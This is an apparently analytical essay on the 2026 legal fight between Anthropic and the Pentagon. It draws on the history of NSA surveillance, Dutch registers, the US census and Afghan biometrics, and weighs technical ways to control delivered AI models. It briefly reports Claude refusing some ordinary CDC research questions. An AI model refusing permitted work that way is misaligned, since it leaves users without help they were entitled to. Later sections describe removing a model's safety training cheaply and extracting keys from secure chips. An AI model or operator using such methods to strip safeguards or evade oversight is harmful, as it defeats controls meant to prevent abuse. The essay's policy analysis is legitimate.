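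Two incidents supported the majority's view of the risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a military operation would break its terms. Neither is very strong evidence. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the refusals. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. But the majority asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

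Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts disagree about motive, and some evidence supports each. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February because Anthropic would not accept a contract term, which fits the majority's account. But a dispute over a term does not explain why the Treasury and the boot supplier had to stop using Claude. Perhaps the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic anyway and the wider campaign was punishment. The distinction gives the next developer little protection, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling even a polite refusal of the term can be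 enough for the government to act against it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

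Meanwhile, both rulings apply. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It is unclear how broadly that exclusion applies in practice. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, while National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to treat the restrictions as active.

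### What did refusing achieve?

Anthropic kept its limit and survived. It had feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. But more consumers began using Claude, and the company's market value was almost $2 trillion when its shares started trading on 19 November. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts might not have lasted until the August ruling.

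The limit did much less for the people it was meant to protect. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic's terms no longer governed most of the Pentagon's use of AI. Nobody outside the government knows whether any agency has since used a rival's model to search Americans' data in bulk. An agency could also run a free, downloadable model on its own computers, where no company could notice.

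Anthropic's refusal may still have improved other companies' terms. OpenAI added its ban on domestic surveillance within days of the dispute, while the public was paying attention, and the Pentagon accepted it. Since the Pentagon accepted that wording from OpenAI, it could probably have reached a compromise with Anthropic too. However, OpenAI had already agreed to all lawful uses, so the Pentagon could accept the ban without giving up its main demand.

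Developers would have more influence if they refused together. The Pentagon would then have to accept the limit, use weaker models or try to compel them under the Defense Production Act. But a company that doesn't refuse gains a contract, as eight had by May. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers signed contracts with the Pentagon.

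Training a model to refuse would guard against a dishonest customer more reliably than a written limit that Anthropic cannot check. But it now also carries more legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit majority treated such training as a form of manipulation that can justify excluding a supplier. A developer that trained its models to refuse illegal orders, as some legal scholars recommend, might face the same argument.

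Emil Michael was still arguing the Pentagon's case the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the two limits in the court record. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, which left open other uses. In May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate matter because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The government was willing to work with a supplier it called untrustworthy to get a capability it could not easily find elsewhere.

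### Would a private veto be any more democratic?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide on them, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

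If a developer with different politics refused to let a later administration use its model to enforce gun laws or investigate polluters, many of Anthropic's supporters would call that corporate interference in government. They therefore have reason to take the same objection to Anthropic seriously. "Mass surveillance" is also a vague phrase. If the company interprets it, a few executives decide a question that affects the whole country, and voters cannot remove them if they decide badly.

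The Pentagon's best evidence for a veto is Michael's testimony about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits in its usage policy, and the offer to grant exceptions loosened those limits. Still, a general should not need a company's permission in the middle of an attack, so a better contract would have defined the exceptions in advance.

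The word "veto" also exaggerates what Anthropic could do, because a veto stops a decision and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months. The word would fit better if one company's model were so far ahead that no substitute existed. Anthropic recommends in its own policy papers that a few American labs hold a large lead over everyone else, which would come closer to that situation. So the objection is fairly weak against Anthropic in 2026 but could become much stronger.

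Limits on watching citizens also differ from limits on fighting a war. When voters elect a president, they give him authority to command the armed forces. It is harder to argue that they give him authority to monitor the people who will decide whether to replace him, since that could make the next election less free. An appointed official wrote the "any lawful use" standard into department policy without a vote in Congress, so a company that rejects it is not overruling the legislature.

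On balance, a developer that publishes its limits before signing a contract, and lets the customer leave, is using its ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. A developer that secretly trained a model to resist its customer's policies would be taking power that nobody gave it. Even published limits are a poor substitute for a law, because they bind only one company's customers and last only as long as the company is willing to keep them.

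Congress made little progress on such a law in 2026. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Another Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Those reports might reveal accidents, but when an agency uses a model as it intends to, there may be no incident to report.

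The November elections could change this. Democrats won both houses and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats lack the 60 votes that most bills need and are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. But a committee needs only a majority to subpoena a contract, so Congress may find out what the Pentagon's suppliers have agreed to well before it can change the terms.

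## What did technology firms' cooperation with US surveillance after 2001 show?

The public knows little about how American agencies now use AI, but much more about how phone and internet companies helped the National Security Agency (NSA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That history is a good test of whether a firm can safely help a democracy's security agencies, because the threat was real, voters had elected the government, and officials assured the companies that their help was legal.

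### Surveillance without a warrant

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The agency began intercepting international calls and emails when it suspected that someone involved had links to terrorism. It also collected phone and internet metadata in bulk, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

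The NSA needed the companies because they owned the cables. The government assured them by letter that the president had authorised the work and that it was lawful. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote secret opinions supporting it. In March 2004 officials who had recently joined the department decided that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis, and several prepared to resign. Bush then changed that part, but the rest continued. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would have offered little protection in those years.

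In 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, discovered that the company was copying internet traffic passing through its cables and sending the copy to a locked room that only NSA-cleared staff could enter. *The New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The next month Klein, who had retired, took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

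Qwest, a phone company in the western United States, had refused to take part. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said the NSA wanted customers' call records without a court order and that he thought handing them over would be illegal. He later claimed the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. No court confirmed this claim, which he made while fighting insider trading charges. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. Qwest's refusal may have protected its own customers, but the NSA got millions of other Americans' records from rival phone companies. Similarly, the Pentagon found other suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms.

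### Congress protects the companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T in January 2006, and customers of several phone companies brought dozens of similar cases. A judge refused to dismiss the AT&T case. But in July 2008 Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified that the president had authorised the surveillance and that officials had told the company it was lawful. The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, so no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

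Supporters of this immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and could not check the government's secret claims. Bankrupting a phone company because it believed the attorney general would be harsh. But the risk of a lawsuit also gives a company good reason to insist on a court order, as Qwest did. After 2008, a company could reasonably expect Congress to protect it from lawsuits if it helped the government without first checking whether doing so was legal.

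The 2008 law also created Section 702 of FISA, which put much of this surveillance under court supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and for handling what the agencies collect. The secret court can approve those rules for up to a year. Officials can then order American companies to hand over the targets' communications without a separate court order for each target.

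The US government had about 350,000 surveillance targets in 2025. When a target emails an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and they can later search the database for the American without a warrant.

### Yahoo's challenge and PRISM

In 2007, Yahoo refused government orders under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, arguing before the secret court that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment. The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed more than $7 billion after 12 weeks, roughly its revenue for the year. Yahoo gave in that May and lost its appeal in August.

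Yahoo couldn't tell its users about its court challenge. A censored version of the appeal ruling came out in 2009 without the company's name, and most of the documents stayed secret until 2014. Other companies therefore had little chance to learn from Yahoo's arguments or support them in public.

The NSA called its collection from internet companies PRISM. In June 2013 newspapers published slides about it that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. According to the slides, collection began with Microsoft in 2007 and Yahoo in 2008, followed by Google, Facebook and the chat service PalTalk in 2009. YouTube was added in 2010, Skype and AOL in 2011, and Apple in 2012. We can't infer from this order which companies were most willing, since the law could compel all of them.

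The slides also described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, which the companies denied. An official inquiry later described a narrower process, in which the government gave a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to supply the associated messages.

Before Snowden's disclosures, secrecy rules stopped companies from publishing how many FISA orders they received. Google had published reports on government requests since 2010, but had to leave these orders out. Within days of the disclosures, the government let companies publish totals that mixed intelligence requests with ordinary police ones. In January 2014, after several companies sued, the government let companies report FISA orders separately, in bands of 1,000 and after a six-month delay. Customers of a company that reported 0 to 999 orders still couldn't tell whether it had received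 any.

In October 2013 another leaked document showed that the NSA and its British partner were secretly tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, even though both companies were already complying with PRISM. A company that agrees to one kind of supervised access cannot assume that the agency will limit itself to that.

### What did the surveillance achieve?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, studied both programmes after Snowden's leaks. It had access to classified information, so its findings are better evidence than the claims of the NSA or its critics.

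The board found no case in which bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. A majority of the board also concluded that the law did not authorise the phone records programme. In 2013 officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events, but the phone records had contributed very little to that.

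Section 702 did much better. The board knew of about 30 cases in which Section 702 surveillance had first revealed a terrorist or plot, and more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it. In 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when it intercepted an email from Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

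The government now says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The board's case-by-case evidence is more convincing, because the 60% figure measures how much officials use the information, not how many attacks it prevents or whether they could have got it another way.

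The two results make it hard to call helping the agencies simply right or wrong. Refusing every request might have let a bombing happen, but handing over all phone records would have sacrificed customers' privacy for almost nothing. Companies heard similar assurances about national security with both kinds of request.

### Improper searches

The NSA broke the secret court's rules for the phone programme, which allowed it to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard.

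The FBI's misuse of Section 702 was a bigger problem. In an April 2022 opinion, the court reported more than 278,000 improper searches of FISA data and compliance problems going back to 2018, according to Lawfare. The FBI had searched for people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. It also searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to a civil liberties coalition's letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

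Some of these searches may have been careless rather than political, but the searches for donors show that a power meant for foreigners abroad can be used on people taking part in an American election.

The FBI changed its system in 2021 and 2022 so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress wrote approval rules into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the FBI's own figures, which show that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

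Defenders of the programme deny that these searches need a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government can read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax return from the tax agency without a warrant. It notes that the secret court has agreed four times. But people file tax returns knowing that officials will read them, which is not true of an email to a cousin abroad. A federal judge in Brooklyn has since ruled that the FBI violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant.

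### Did democratic checks work?

The four main problems took between 3 and 14 years to correct:

| Problem | Began | Who revealed it | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | Leakers and journalists, 2005 | Secret court took over supervision, 2007 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | Snowden, 2013 | Congress ended the programme, 2015 |
| Section 702 collection of emails between Americans | 2008 | The government told the secret court, 2011 | The court required new rules, 2011 |
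| Improper FBI searches | 2018 or earlier | Government auditors and the secret court | New FBI systems, 2021–22, and a new law, 2024 |

The hopeful reading is that democratic checks worked, but late. Judges objected, an independent board investigated, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. The act left phone records with the companies and required the NSA to request specific ones. It also required the government to publish versions or summaries of the secret court's important opinions, which helped the public learn about the FBI's searches.

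The less hopeful reading is that these checks worked only because insiders broke the law. The secret court approved the bulk phone programme from 2006 onwards, and members of the intelligence committees knew about it, but neither the court nor the committees ended it. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators knew this was false but could not legally correct him in public.

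The leak also made a legal challenge possible. Snowden's documents included an order to Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the programme affected it. An appeals court ruled the programme illegal in May 2015. The plaintiffs in the wiretapping case that the Supreme Court dismissed in 2013 had lacked proof that the surveillance affected them.

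Each reading fits different rows of the table. Auditors and judges caught officials who broke rules the court already knew about. They did much less when the president bypassed the court, or when the court accepted a secret and very broad interpretation of the law. It took leaks to expose those problems. The word "illegal" fits some leakers better than others, since prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act but never charged Klein.

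Companies corrected some of the problem themselves by adding encryption. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres, and by 2016 WhatsApp was encrypting all its messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. A company can't hand over the contents of a message that it can't read, although it may still have to reveal who sent it and when. Once in place, this protection didn't depend on a court or a whistleblower, but the companies added it largely because Snowden's leaks had embarrassed them.

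### The checks since 2025

Several of the institutions that corrected these abuses are now weaker. In January 2025 President Trump told the oversight board's Democratic members to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, so he dismissed them. This left only one member, a Republican, and The Record reports that the board could no longer open or close projects.

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had broken the law by firing members of the civil liberties oversight board and ordered their reinstatement, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). An appeals court suspended the ruling on 1 July, in D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Walton had also ordered Yahoo to comply with surveillance demands in 2008.

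In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Bracewell, *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions*). That makes the privacy board members' case harder, although their lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had meant the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The board once told the public that the phone programme was nearly useless, but it could not now begin a similar study of AI because it has only one member.

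In 2025, the FBI closed an office that monitored Section 702 abuses, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general had found the office understaffed and in the process of merging with another division. The inspector general also found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules in the year to April 2025. Although this is a large improvement, he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely in the past.

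The official figures may also leave out some searches. On 17 March 2026 the secret court objected to software filters that let analysts narrow a set of results to one American's messages without recording a search. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that neither the audits nor the annual count included such searches. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but by late October it had published neither. Two Democratic senators accused it of hiding the ruling while it asked Congress to renew the programme.

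Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions while members argued about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Many Democrats objected to Trump's acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, while some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement.

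The surveillance continued because the court's approval from March lasts until March 2027 and the law keeps existing orders in force. The court had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when the temporary law used against Yahoo expired during the case. Some phone companies had warned they might stop taking part if Section 702 expired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still hold companies in contempt for refusing, and that companies keep their protection from lawsuits.

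In November Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (testimony summarised in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Administration officials still wanted a renewal, and some members of Congress hoped to attach one to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to act before his party took control in January, because Democrats would probably demand more changes. He says he has seen "zero evidence of abuse" under Trump. Civil liberties groups asked Congress to wait and hold a separate debate on warrants. By mid-November negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the defence bill.

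Surveillance can therefore continue for nine months after Congress refuses to renew the power that authorizes it. This check is slow, but the expiry date at least forces a public debate every few years. Congress has no similar deadline for reconsidering the agencies' use of AI.

### How far does this apply to AI suppliers?

AI developers have more freedom to refuse the government than Yahoo had. Yahoo faced a court order and ruinous fines, whereas no court has ordered an AI developer to supply its model to the Pentagon. Developers are therefore more responsible for the customers they choose, although the government's threats against Anthropic show that refusing can still be expensive.

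AI developers may also know less than those firms did about what they are helping the government do. Google could see which accounts the government asked for, but Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks. Klein discovered AT&T's secret room because the government had put it in his workplace, but an AI company's employees may never see the intelligence system that uses their model. Those who do will usually have security clearances, so they could go to prison for describing it to a journalist. Fewer people will also see the system if AI replaces analysts.

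The government can also ask AI companies for data, as it asked the phone companies, because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and plans. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help with Section 702 surveillance. A developer that stores foreigners' conversations might well be covered. It could reduce the danger by deleting conversations quickly, as the messaging companies reduced it with encryption.

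The precedent gives some support to supplying frontier AI to agencies under a public law, with a court that can inspect what they do. Section 702 produced useful intelligence, and auditors were eventually able to use its records to count improper searches. In 2001 the phone companies had only private assurances from the attorney general, which gave the public no comparable way to check on the agencies.

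But even Section 702's rules assume that an official searches for a particular person. An analyst could ask an AI model to summarise what a foreign activist's American friends think about the president. The model would read the friends' messages to answer, even though nobody had typed an American's name. The secret court has ruled that filtering results down to one American counts as a search. But if the government does not also count the model's reading as a search, the FBI's annual count of searches for Americans could fall to zero while its agents learn more about Americans than before.

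## What happens to the AI when the government that received it changes?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Joe Biden was president, but Donald Trump won the election that month, and his administration inherited the arrangement when he took office in January, about ten weeks after the first use. It later withdrew Biden's rules on AI in national security and demanded that Anthropic drop its last limits on military use.

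If a developer regretted supplying a government, whether it could take its AI back would depend mostly on whose computers were running it.

### Hosted access and delivered copies

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus fairly ordinary software to run it. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the government sends questions over a network, so the developer can close the account in minutes. When Anthropic switched off two models on government orders in June 2026, even parts of the National Security Agency lost access.

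When a government receives its own copy of a model, the weights sit on machines that the government controls, often on a network with no internet connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Running a single copy takes expensive chips, but one or two servers would be enough.

In a middle case, a cloud company runs the model for the government on a secure network. That company can cut off access even if the developer can't, at least until officials take control of the data center.

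### The claim that the government dropped

The lawsuits over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk produced unusually good evidence about Claude Gov. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Department of War (DoW) official who had negotiated with the company, declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's Claude around the time of an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

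Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". The company had been accused of planning sabotage, so it had a motive to say this. The government's retreat is better evidence, because the Pentagon runs the systems and had strong reason to contradict the company if it could.

In Washington, the government took longer to drop its claim that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Michael submitted a new declaration listing ways it could do so, and the judges asked both sides to address the question, which the law firm Jones Walker quotes. Anthropic answered that its engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department let them in and supervised them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned the claim there too by the time of the ruling. The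 government still won, because Anthropic trains the model and could build restrictions into a later version.

The facts that clear Anthropic of sabotage also make it less likely that a developer could restrain a future government. If a president used Claude Gov to pick out his opponents, Anthropic could not see or stop it. The company also has no technical way to check that a customer has erased every copy of a model. National Law Review reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but the department no longer wanted the model. A government that wanted to keep an old model could decline the replacement.

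The public record doesn't show whether Pentagon staff could copy the weights to other machines, or whether a contractor's security would prevent it. A developer should find that out before delivery.

### What stays besides the weights

Contracts bind the United States rather than a particular president, so the next administration inherits a clause permitting any lawful use, along with the power to change what is lawful. It can also be hard for the supplier to stop serving the government. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United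 States Department of War*.

Trained staff and data systems may outlast any contract. Palantir's software connects a model to maps, intelligence reports and lists of targets. If the Pentagon replaced Claude as smoothly as Palantir's technology chief claims, the model was one of the easier parts to change. The databases and the people who knew how to use them remained.

Taking back a model would therefore do little about a system that had already linked the records of millions of people. The historical precedents all concern such records, which officials first collected for purposes that seemed harmless or defensible.

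### Dutch population registers

Dutch towns kept a register of every resident for ordinary administration, and it included each person's religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register separately. Nearly all did, and officials could check their answers against the existing records.

The staff who ran the Dutch population registers also stayed on after the German invasion. Before it, the Dutch government had declined to make people carry identity cards. Jacob Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, then designed a card for the occupiers that was exceptionally hard to forge. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry, but they destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the deportations had already been going on for eight months.

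Jews in the Netherlands died at a much higher rate than those in neighbouring countries. Marnix Croes gives these estimates in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006):

| Country | Jewish population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% |
| France | 320,000 | 25% |

Historians disagree about whether the registers explain the whole difference. The occupiers had Jews registered in Belgium and France too, and the Paris police used their card index for mass arrests. Survival also varied a great deal between Dutch towns, although they all used the same registration system. Croes emphasizes how hard the local German security police hunted for people in hiding. The SS also had more freedom to act in the Netherlands than in Belgium, where the German army governed, or in France, where the Vichy government kept some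 bargaining power.

The registers probably made deportation faster and hiding harder, but nobody can say how many of the deaths they account for. The case does show that a murderous government can take over a well-run civilian system within days and keep most of its staff.

### The American census

The United States used census data against its own residents without an invasion or a change of government. The law required the Census Bureau to keep individuals' answers to the 1940 census confidential. Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau was producing tables of where Japanese Americans lived. It later gave the army counts for areas as small as a city block, and one of its senior statisticians went to California to help plan the removal of Japanese Americans. The government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

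These tables contained no names, so the bureau could say it had kept its promise. In March 1942, Congress suspended the promise. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in 2007 that in 1943 the bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

The army could have interned people without the census, since it ordered them to report and most obeyed. The block counts mainly saved it time and showed how many people to expect. But Franklin Roosevelt was president both when the census was taken and when the army used it, and a frightened democracy changed the rules lawfully. Under a plan that reviews a government's access only after a coup or a stolen election, this case would not have led to a review.

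### Biometric records in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government scanned the eyes and fingerprints of millions of people to catch bomb-makers and to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. When the government fell in August 2021, the Taliban captured handheld scanners and took over the ministries. *MIT Technology Review* reported that one payroll system held about half a million records on soldiers and police, some with the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for them.

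It is much less clear how the Taliban used all this. Human Rights Watch (2022) interviewed a former commander who said that the Taliban had taken his fingerprints and scanned his irises while detaining him. The United Nations counted at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by June 2023, but no public evidence shows how many of the victims the Taliban found through biometrics rather than through informants, neighbours or paper files.

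Afghanistan allows a comparison of hosted and delivered systems. The main American military database was in West Virginia, and the Taliban could not get into it by capturing a scanner in Kandahar. But scanners also stored records locally. In 2022 German security researchers bought one on eBay for $68 and found the details of 2,632 people, mostly Afghans and Iraqis, on an unencrypted memory card. Soldiers needed the local copies because a connection may fail during a battle, and the Pentagon wants its own copy of Claude for the same reason.

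### Licences that expire

A developer could license a model for a year at a time, but this would restrain only a government that respects the contract. When the federal government infringes a copyright, American law usually lets the owner sue only for money, so a developer might win damages while the agency kept using the model.

A technical expiry date is stronger. The developer encrypts the weights so that they run only inside a secure chip, and only with a key that the developer renews. But a government that owns the chip can attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from secure computing systems running on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government would have.

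The risk of losing the AI in wartime depends on how long the key lasts. If the key lasts 90 days, an agency that cannot reach the developer for three months loses its AI, possibly in the middle of a war. If the key lasts a year and has a six-month grace period, honest users are fairly safe from losing access, but a leader who seized power the day after a renewal could use the model for another 18 months.

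### Hosted access only

A developer that hosts everything on its own servers could cut off a customer at once. This would work quite well against a small foreign customer with no power over the company. It would work much less well against the American government, which can threaten the developer, compel it to continue or seize its servers. The developer's executives might also support the president and choose not to cut off access.

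Hosting would also make Michael's original fear reasonable, because the company could shut off the model halfway through an operation. Soldiers would need a working connection, and the government would have to send classified material to a private firm's machines. Allies would also face the risk that Washington could order the shutdown, as it did in June. An intelligence agency could still do a lot of its work on hosted models, but a warship could not if the enemy was jamming its communications.

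### Keys shared between branches of government

Suppose the model needed a fresh key every few months, and the Pentagon could not produce the key alone. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. With more complicated curves, a designer can require any number of holders to combine their points.

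A court and a congressional committee might each hold a share. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing to answer in time when the Pentagon has a proper reason to renew, and a 20% chance of going along with an improper renewal. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two act independently:

| Besides the Pentagon, renewal needs | Proper renewal fails | Improper renewal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
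| Both the court and the committee | 9.75% | 4% |
| Either one | 0.25% | 36% |

Making the system reliable in war also makes it easier to abuse. A president whose party controlled the committee would have a better chance of abusing it than these figures indicate. Officials may also bypass a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

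Amodei proposes an off switch for autonomous weapons. The weapons would work until a judge or legal panel stopped them, which would hinder the military far less in wartime than having to ask permission first. But judges can only stop misuse they know about, so an off switch would work better for drones over a city than for a secret programme that reads messages.

Other branches would also need their own secure access to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. This was a good idea, but the GSA answers to the president. On the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, the GSA suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts.

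### Models trained to answer to courts

Amodei also suggests training these weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. A model trained this way would keep that training on an isolated network, because the effects of training are stored in the weights.

However, a government that holds the weights can train it away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Doing the same to a frontier model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter a state. Delivering the weights in encrypted form would make retraining harder, so this remedy depends partly on the secure chips described above.

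Isolation also makes court orders harder to enforce, because a model on a closed network receives only the information its operators give it. If a judge orders a surveillance programme to stop, the officials running it could decline to pass the order on. To prevent this, the court could sign its orders cryptographically, and the model could be built to work only if it has a recent signed message confirming that no such order exists. But then a lost connection to the courthouse would disable the model, which is the same problem that short licences have. The safeguard also wouldn't help if the new government had already filled the courts with loyalists, because the model would obey their orders.

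### Do old models stop mattering?

One counterargument is that AI models become outdated so fast that an inherited one will soon be of little use. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas telling Anthropic's lawyer in May that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". Amodei has similarly forecast that a country three years behind could be like swordsmen facing Marines. If so, a new regime with only its predecessor's model would be no match for a foreign army with the latest one.

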